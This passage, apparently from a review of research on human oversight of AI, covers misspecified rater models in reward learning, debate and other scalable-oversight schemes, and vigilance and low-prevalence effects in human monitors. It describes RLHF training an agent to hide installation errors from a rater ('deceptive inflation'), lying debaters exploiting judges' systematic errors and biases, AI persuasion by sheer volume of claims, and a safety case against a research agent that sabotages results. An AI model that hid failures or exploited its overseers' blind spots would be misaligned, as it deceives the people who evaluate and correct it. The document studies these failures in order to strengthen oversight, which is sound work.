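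No behaviour model will ever be perfect, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in what the machine learns. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that such large errors are possible in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose preferences the machine gets badly wrong. The construction makes her behaviour depart from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which a real bias is unlikely to do.

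They also prove a reassuring result. If D is the average difference between actual and modelled behaviour (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), then

expected squared error in the learned reward ≤ (2/c) × D

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Many natural biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

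They also tested the relationship on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and many crashed before reaching the landing pad because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers changed the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these people, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank steadily. This supports the bound, though the program had to learn only one number.

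The bound gives less assurance for RLHF because D is an average. If the rater model predicts that 30 per cent of raters will choose a polished wrong answer and 70 per cent do, the divergence for that pair of answers is about 0.34. If such pairs make up 1 per cent of the data, they add only 0.0034 to the average. But training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, so these answers may become much more common than they were in the data. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some environments amplify small errors in the learned reward.

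*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) addresses a different weakness of the Boltzmann model, its assumption that each error is independent of the last. In the paper's example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If her goal is to arrive quickly, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. The proposed alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, meaning complete ways of behaving, and gives better policies higher probability. Four days on route A make it likely that her policy is to take route A, so this model predicts that she will take it again.

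They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play, and it adapted to a player within a game of less than three minutes. However, the researchers built the players' goals into the model. If the goal were unknown, four days on route A could also mean that the walker likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring goals to future work.

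### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in these models know what they are choosing between, even when they choose badly. But a person who rates an AI agent often sees only a log or a final message. Lang and colleagues model a rater who uses what she sees to form a belief about what happened, then compares options by their expected value under that belief. They keep the Boltzmann formula for her choices. They admit the formula is false but consider it optimistic, because real raters probably do worse.

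Lang and colleagues give examples in which an agent installs software while a rater reads its log. In one, the agent can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 3, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −2, and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance that the agent never tried, so she values it at −0.2. Her ratings of an agent that hides errors therefore average 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4, compared with 1 for an agent that installs openly, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. It would train the agent to install openly only if she thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than half the time. Lang and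 colleagues call this failure "deceptive inflation", in which the agent scores higher because the rater overestimates its performance more.

The other failure, "overjustification", occurs when the agent wastes effort on proving that it did well. Suppose an installation succeeds 90 per cent of the time and normally produces no message unless it fails. The agent can also print a long log, which the rater dislikes, so that success is worth only 2. A visible failure is again worth −1. How the options look depends on how probable the rater thinks it is that an empty log means success:

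| Agent's behaviour | True value | Apparent value if she thinks 40% | Apparent value if she thinks 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, print only errors | 2.6 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Install, print a long log | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Don't install | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A sceptical rater teaches the agent to print long logs, and a trusting one teaches it to skip the installation. No level of trust teaches it the best behaviour, which is to install quietly, because that risks a visible error while doing nothing produces the same clean log without the risk.

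Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same log, and RLHF favours a behaviour that is not truly best over one that is, then the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A system that knows what the rater believes can correct for those beliefs. If she values an empty log at 1.2, thinks it means success 40 per cent of the time, and gives no value to a skipped installation, then success must be worth 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 to her. In four test cases with simulated raters, learning with the correct belief model found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Even with a perfect belief model, the system may not be able to learn all of the rater's values, because if two outcomes always produce the same log, it can learn only an average of their values from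 her ratings.

### Adding beliefs and response times

Knowing the rater's beliefs in this detail is unrealistic, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct. A rater's score is the sum of the features she thinks are present, each multiplied by how much she values it. This also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a whole proof but can't tell whether it is valid.

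With suitable numbers, the approach can correct the tax example. Suppose raters value correctness at 3 and clarity at 1:

| Answer | Believed correctness | Actual correctness | Clarity | Score on beliefs | Score on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Clumsy, right | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 | 2.15 | 3.35 |

Given their beliefs, the raters prefer the polished answer by 0.85, which produces the 70 to 30 split. A system that knows these beliefs can attribute the votes to believed correctness and, with enough other comparisons, work out how much the raters value correctness. When it applies that value to the facts, the right answer scores 2.45 higher. The system still needs a way to establish the facts, and it can't learn what the raters believed from the votes alone.

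Lang and Forré show that an inexact belief model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the raters' beliefs vary enough to separate the features. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the features people use. Their paper is theoretical, and they do not test this suggestion.

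Other recent work measures how long raters take to choose. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence builds faster when the options differ more in value, so strong preferences produce quick choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore treats faster responses as a sign of stronger preferences.

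In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the evidence starts at 0 and stops at +1/2 or −1/2, and its average speed is the difference in value. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The average end point is P − 1/2, where P is the probability of choosing the better option, so

difference in value = (P − 1/2) / average response time

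Response times are most useful when raters nearly always agree. Differences of 5 and 8 both produce agreement above 99 per cent, so they are hard to tell apart by counting votes, but the average response times are about 0.10 and 0.06 in the model's units. The same paper considers a reward model that adapts to new raters from a few examples in its input, without retraining. The paper proves that such a model can't adapt correctly to every new rater from choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle.

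Response times show how strong a preference is, but not whether it rests on a mistake. They can also mislead when raters are in a hurry. If a deadline makes the tax raters decide in half the time and they still split 70 to 30, the formula doubles the wrong answer's advantage from 0.85 to 1.7. The method in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) keeps small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned reward, but this protection does not extend to an error as large as halving every response time.

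## People as judges of work they cannot check

The raters who preferred the polished tax answer could have found its mistake by looking up the rule. Other work is harder to check. If an AI system writes a proof thousands of pages long, or a research plan that would take months to test, a person may be unable to tell whether it is sound, however carefully she reads. AI researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Several proposals keep a person as the judge but make her task easier, and each relies on an idealised model of her.

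### Approval on reflection

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. His post *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, warns that artificial agents that pursue their own objectives and are as smart as people could shape the future as much as people do. Such a goal-directed agent picks the action it expects to produce the best outcome by some fixed measure, whereas an approval-directed agent, as defined in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, picks the action its operator would consider best "upon reflection".

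A goal-directed agent may have a reason to skip an approval prompt, but an approval-directed agent has none if the employee would object to skipping it. The design is also less demanding for her than writing down a goal, because she judges one action at a time instead of every possible future. But V, the measure of her approval, depends on what she would think after reflection, and her click on "approve" during a busy afternoon is weak evidence of that. Christiano notes that a formal definition of V would need formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection".

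His later idea, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), defines reflection more precisely. A person answers a question with the help of copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, without limit. To decide whether a company can delete its whole archive, she might ask one copy about each department, and each copy might ask others about single folders, with none doing more than a morning's work.

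HCH assumes that hard questions divide into easy ones and that small errors stay small. If an answer needs 100 parts to be right and each copy of the human independently gets its part wrong 1 per cent of the time, all 100 unchecked parts are right in only 37 per cent of cases. Having more copies check the work doesn't remove the human's systematic errors, because every copy shares them.

Nobody can run HCH, but a training method called iterated amplification imitates it. A person splits a question into parts, an AI system answers them, the person combines the answers, and developers train the system on the result.

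### A debate, step by step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who wins. Suppose an employee must judge whether an agent can safely delete a folder of 12,000 payroll files, but has no time to open them.

1. Both systems see the question and state their answers. Alice answers "delete" and Bob answers "keep".
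2. Alice argues that the backup server holds a copy of every file.
3. Bob replies that it has no copy of the file for March.
4. Alice replies that the March records are in a backup file called "first quarter".
5. Bob replies that this file ends in February.
6. The employee opens that one file, sees that it ends in February, and rules for Bob.

The debate is a zero-sum game between two systems, so whatever one gains the other loses. Developers train both systems to win debates on many questions. After training, they can use the answers without running the debates.

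The employee opened only one file out of thousands, but it settled the matter because Bob chose it. If Alice had been right, Bob would have had no missing file to name. A single line of argument is therefore evidence about all the others, provided both debaters are strong enough to pick their best one. This requires unusual rules. A debater who switches arguments loses, and refuting just one of the opponent's points is enough to win.

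Oversight by debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

### The complexity analogy

To estimate how much debate could widen the range of questions a person can judge, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm, H, that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

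| What the judge sees | Formula | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's statement and Bob's reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length grows polynomially | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she has a statement for which H returns yes whatever Bob replies. The last row gives the theorem that, with optimal play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but they have not proved it.

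For example, Alice says how many primes there are below one million, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and this one test, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true total.

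Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and H, the human judge, never makes a mistake. They expect amplification to be similarly powerful in theory, since PSPACE also describes recursion of polynomial depth.

### Errors that a debater can find

If the judge in the prime-counting game makes a mistake at random on 1 per cent of numbers, a false total wins about one debate in a hundred, wherever Alice hides the error. Training therefore still favours the truth.

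Now suppose the judge is right about every number except 91, which she thinks is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice can claim one prime too many and place the extra one at 91. Bob can only follow the false count down to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. If Alice gives the true total, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and win. So a judge who is wrong about one number in a million rewards the wrong total every time. The Boltzmann model in the previous section cannot represent this error because it treats mistakes as random.

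Irving and colleagues saw something similar in a test with a program as the judge. The program had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the errors on random pixels had been fairly scattered. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

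Irving and colleagues worry most that human judges will show belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They also doubt that people can reliably check a proof step containing terms they don't know, or will accept that one refuted point decides a debate when another point sounded convincing. They suggest remedies such as taking majority votes, training judges, selecting better ones, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

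### Putting people in every role

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that machine learning research cannot settle these doubts, because they concern human psychology. They expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies, so a judge who changes her mind when someone points out her bias would become more accurate, while one who welcomes arguments for her prejudices would become more prejudiced. Debate may work only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and in 2019 nobody knew whether people were above it.

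A later result with an AI judge complicates this account. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than it helped the standard judge. This may only mean that the weakened judge was still above the threshold.

AI systems could not debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both judge and debaters. The experimenters would tell one debater to lie and see which debater won. A useful task needs a known answer, a plausible false one, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts the judge can check. It should also avoid "tells", such as a human liar's hesitation, which an AI system would not show.

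In one debate test, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it, and each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But a judge could ruin the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details, because people find it hard to invent details that fast.

The other main design uses experts as debaters and a layperson as the judge. In an informal trial about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present during the debate believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know this, so never corrected it. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second trial by letting a judge ask questions. The misunderstanding was not a bias or a lapse of attention, and a designer could easily have missed it without testing the debate on a person.

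They also asked whether good judges of one subject are good judges of another, and whether training could produce "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who outperform professionals. Another difficulty is that the experiments must test the best lies. If the liars are unpractised, honesty may win only because nobody has yet found the lies that would fool the judge.

### What human judges got right

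In the first experiments with human judges, two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about texts too long to read in the time they had. Short debates did not make their answers more accurate. Later work gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In this setting, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further.

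The hidden text matters for interpreting these results because an honest debater can quote it. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used language models as judges. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong prior beliefs. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. With debate, people were right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for language models instructed to judge as particular kinds of people.

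*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

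| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second row and the two voting rows were statistically significant, but the second row is weaker evidence than this suggests. A group that starts below 50 per cent will improve if some people switch answers at random. The percentages also imply about 90 judges in that row, so the 95 per cent interval for the final figure runs from roughly 47 to 68 per cent, which includes chance. The voting results combine the answers of people who had judged separately. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

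People in the pooled sample were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. A company could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, although a judge may feel sure in the areas where her judgement is worst.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win by style. They used AI to generate 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway the judge by anchoring them on early information, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or being wordy. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

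The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2, whether or not that side was right. No single device had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure describes selected examples. This selection is realistic for training, which also favours arguments that sway the judge. Wordiness is a questionable test of bias, because the wordy side got an extra supporting reason and a sensible judge might give that some weight.

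The reported effect of speaking order was larger. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. Only 30 per cent of the judges correctly identified which side had used a device, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but nobody has tested this yet.

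Any kind of help is harder to design when the judge has already seen an AI system's answer and knows that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to give such judges meaningful assistance in two studies. The section on reliance covers the related problem of automation bias.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strongly AI systems can influence a person when no one else argues the other side. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. AI systems moved the ratings by 4.6 points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about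 eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When they were limited to the length and speed of human messages, they did no better than coached debaters. The restriction cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at sensing falsehood. Their impression that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

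These results don't show that people judge debates badly, because agreeing with a policy or giving to charity is not an error, and each person heard only one side, as in consultancy. In a debate, the opponent would be just as persuasive and could point out the false claims. The results suggest that a judge shouldn't rely on her sense of who is lying. They also suggest a risk for debate, because an opponent with limited space can answer only a few of 37 claims. One refutation is enough under the rules, but the other 36 claims may still impress a judge. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, which is a simple precaution.

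### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The argument has four main claims: training has made the agent good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the agent stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

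Human judgement supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out" during training, so they require only a limit on systematic error. People's verdicts must not differ too much from the truth. Because human time is expensive, a program imitates the judges, and its verdicts must not differ too much from theirs. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not help most of the AI judges they tested, which is a reason to worry about replacing people with programs.

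Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about human judges. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. In other fields, they could check whether the judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues list the weaknesses of this evidence: results from mathematics may not carry over, judges may have unknown biases, and nobody knows how low the error has to be. They conclude that no strong argument of this kind is possible yet, and that obtaining good human input will be among the hardest parts.

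As the prime-counting example shows, researchers would need to measure the judges' error rate on the disputes that a trained debater steers towards, rather than their average accuracy. If 300 trial debates against such debaters produced no wrong verdict, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below about 1 per cent. Carro and colleagues' judges were wrong in 42 per cent of the basic debates, though AI researchers judging work in their own field might do much better.

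A limit measured today may not hold for stronger debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases rarely consider hazards across a system's whole life, whereas older safety-critical industries do.

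Buhl and colleagues add a check for finished research papers. The company debates each paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing each debate independently, it will pass all five of five debates only about 3 times in 10,000. If it passes because the judges all miss the same kind of flaw, holding five debates is no more likely to catch it than holding one.

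## Sustained attention and rare failures

Unlike the judge of a debate, who has something to assess throughout, an overseer who monitors a reliable machine may wait hours before anything needs her attention, and she has to notice when it does. Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as time on the task increases.

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators on British military aircraft were missing German submarines. He imitated their work with a clock hand that moved in small, equal steps over a blank face and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. In the results he published in 1948, detection fell by 10 to 15 per cent in the first half hour and declined more slowly after that.

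In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that most later studies found the same early drop, although the curve describes groups better than individuals. They also discuss Hancock's objection that the decrement is a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make people keep watch. Studies of automated driving and military surveillance found similar declines in realistic conditions, but in a study of mammogram reading, the ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall with time. A designer therefore can't assume that the curve from a clock experiment fits another job.

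### Why detection falls during a watch

According to overload theories, watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. Performance should then decline more steeply on harder tasks, and several experiments found that it does. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites one in which accuracy fell more over time when the task relied on memory for locations.

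Underload theories hold that performance suffers because monotony lets attention drift to other thoughts. They predict that a more demanding task should help, and there is evidence for this too. People did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and they reported more stray thoughts as a session went on. Early versions of the theory held that monotony lowers arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that this doesn't explain why people find watching tiring and stressful. The two sets of findings would fit together if people did best at a moderate load. One experiment found that pattern, but others did not always replicate it.

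Opportunity-cost models assume that mental capacity stays constant during the watch. The person weighs, usually unconsciously, the benefit of continuing against other uses of her attention, which become more attractive over time. Rewards should help distinguish this explanation from depletion, because a bonus can make the task more worthwhile but can't restore depleted capacity. In experiments, rewards improved detection, but only briefly. Neither explanation easily accounts for such a brief improvement unless people keep a reserve that they use only when the stakes justify it. Some researchers have proposed such a reserve, but nobody has confirmed it.

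Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, describe a field that still has no consensus on what causes the decrement. The disagreement matters to designers because rest breaks are the obvious remedy for depletion, while a bored overseer may need more to do.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer who misses a bad action may have been unable to tell it from a harmless one, or she may have suspected it but decided the evidence was too weak to act on. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell bad actions from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before she acts.

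Suppose each case gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is, as a number. For harmless cases the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for bad cases the mean is d′. She stops a case if its number exceeds d′/2 + c. When c is 0, her threshold lies midway between the two means, and a positive c makes her more reluctant to stop anything. If p is the prevalence of bad cases, the criterion that minimises her expected losses is

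c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

With a sensitivity of 2, this gives:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best criterion | Bad cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The overseer in the second row is as skilled as the one in the first. She lets through 90 per cent of the bad cases because nearly every suspicious case is harmless, and refusing a harmless case is an error. She makes about 95 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 100 if she approved everything without looking and nearly 1,600, mostly false alarms, if she used the criterion from the first row. An organisation that judges its overseers by their total number of errors therefore encourages near-automatic approval.

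The payroll employee in the earlier example has a sensitivity of about 2.7. If she minimised her total errors, she would stop about 35 per cent of bad deletions at a prevalence of 1 per cent and 10 per cent at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, instead of 73 per cent.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also matters for explaining the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent analyses that attribute it mainly to a stricter criterion and to lapses, in which a person doesn't take in the case. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is less consistent. Changing what the overseer expects, or the consequences she faces for a miss, may move her criterion back, but it cannot help her catch a case she didn't take in.

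### Searching for rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In screening tasks, unlike in Mackworth's, the images stay in view until the searcher moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), so a momentary lapse is less likely to be the cause.

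A miss rate of 30 per cent need not mean the searchers were careless, since it may be lower than the rate that would minimise total errors. If they also had a false alarm rate of 7 per cent at the higher prevalence, their sensitivity was about 3, and someone with that sensitivity who minimised total errors at 1 per cent prevalence would miss about 53 per cent of targets. This comparison is rough because the false alarm rate is an assumption.

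*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the effect in several groups, including trained radiologists and American airport security officers. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, a much lower prevalence than in most laboratory tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, although low prevalence may not be the only cause.

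*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while the average change in sensitivity was close to zero. Professional experience made no reliable difference. The size of the shift is uncertain because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data and smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias.

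Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. At low prevalence, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many workplaces give no such feedback, so they warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in those workplaces. In some classification tasks without feedback, people drifted the other way and began to count more cases as targets. An overseer's criterion may therefore depend on which of her errors colleagues tell her about. If she hears a complaint after every needless refusal but learns of a bad deletion only months later, the feedback pushes her towards approval.

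People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image and were quicker to answer that no target was present. An employee who has stopped opening folders before she approves their deletion behaves similarly.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Planted test cases, a related remedy, are a matter of interface design. Rewards help to some extent. In the formula for the best criterion, a higher penalty for misses can fully offset lower prevalence. But in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence affected performance more than reward did, although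 larger rewards for rare targets made people faster and more accurate at finding them.

### When looking away is sensible

Calling these misses failures of attention assumes that more attention would have been worth the effort. One way to check is to use models like the one the engineering psychologist John Senders developed in the 1960s, which calculated how often a person should look at each dial on an instrument panel based on how quickly its reading changed. In such models, a person monitoring well has no reason to keep watching a dial that hardly moves.

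The same reasoning works for faults. Suppose a look costs k, faults begin at a rate of λ per hour, and each fault costs L for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the overseer looks every T hours, a fault waits half an interval on average, so her hourly cost is k/T + λLT/2. The interval with the lowest cost is

T = √(2k / λL)

If checking a machine takes an operator one minute, a fault begins every 100 hours, and each hour a fault goes unnoticed causes 50 minutes of extra work, she should check every two hours. If the machine improves so that a fault begins only every 10,000 hours, she should check every 20 hours. A fault will then go unnoticed for ten hours on average, even though she is checking as often as she should.

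Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised research on complacency in 2000, arguing that a missed fault does not prove that the person monitoring a machine was complacent. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its known failure rate and the stakes warrant, so a researcher who alleges it needs a benchmark for how often the person should have checked.

Economists generalise the idea as rational inattention, a framework that Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a person in this framework as maximising her expected payoff minus the mental effort of acquiring information. The model measures that effort by how much the information reduces her uncertainty, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. When misses and false alarms are equally harmful and prevalence is 50 per cent, some attention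 is always worthwhile. At 1 per cent prevalence, the best policy is to give no attention and allow everything if the effort of acquiring one bit exceeds about 15 per cent of the harm from an error.

Less attention does not always lead to worse decisions, because a machine's advice may supply what the person no longer looks up. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reports that Boyacı and colleagues proved that machine predictions never make decisions worse on average in a simple case with two possible states and two actions. The paper examines when advice helps and when it harms decisions once the person adjusts how much she checks. It assumes that she takes the effort of checking into account, but it does not subtract that effort when judging her decisions. She can therefore benefit from the advice even when her decisions get worse, because she spends less effort on checking.

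An employee and the people harmed by her bad decisions may disagree about whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose that checking a folder takes a minute and always reveals whether deleting it would be harmful. The company loses 600 minutes of work to a bad deletion, but the employee spends only 30 minutes apologising. If 1 per cent of deletions would be harmful, a check saves the company six minutes on average but saves her only 18 seconds, less than the minute it takes. Skipping the check therefore makes sense for her, even though it is complacent by the company's measure. A benchmark for complacency has to specify whose losses count.

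In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a qualitative study of people working with AI agents, how much participants checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This looks like a deliberate use of limited effort. But some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, and one realised it when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. People can't consciously weigh the consequences of a lapse they haven't noticed, although opportunity-cost models allow for unconscious weighing.

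### Better machines and weaker effort

If people check according to what they expect to find, improving the machine should make them check less. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work this out for an organisation that has to choose a project. An employee learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which depends on her effort. An AI system learns it with probability E at no extra cost. If the AI has the final decision, her work matters only when it has learned nothing, so she chooses her effort to satisfy

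g′(e) = (1 − E) × b

where b is her benefit from the project she prefers and g′(e) is the personal cost of a little more effort. A better AI raises E and lowers the right-hand side.

In the worked example, the AI succeeds with probability E, and the employee's best choice of effort is 1 − E. If she and the organisation want the same project, the chance of finding it is E + (1 − E)². This chance is 100 per cent without any AI, 75 per cent with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 91 per cent with one that succeeds nine times in ten. The example optimistically assumes that an unaided employee never fails, but it explains why an organisation might deliberately limit the quality of its AI.

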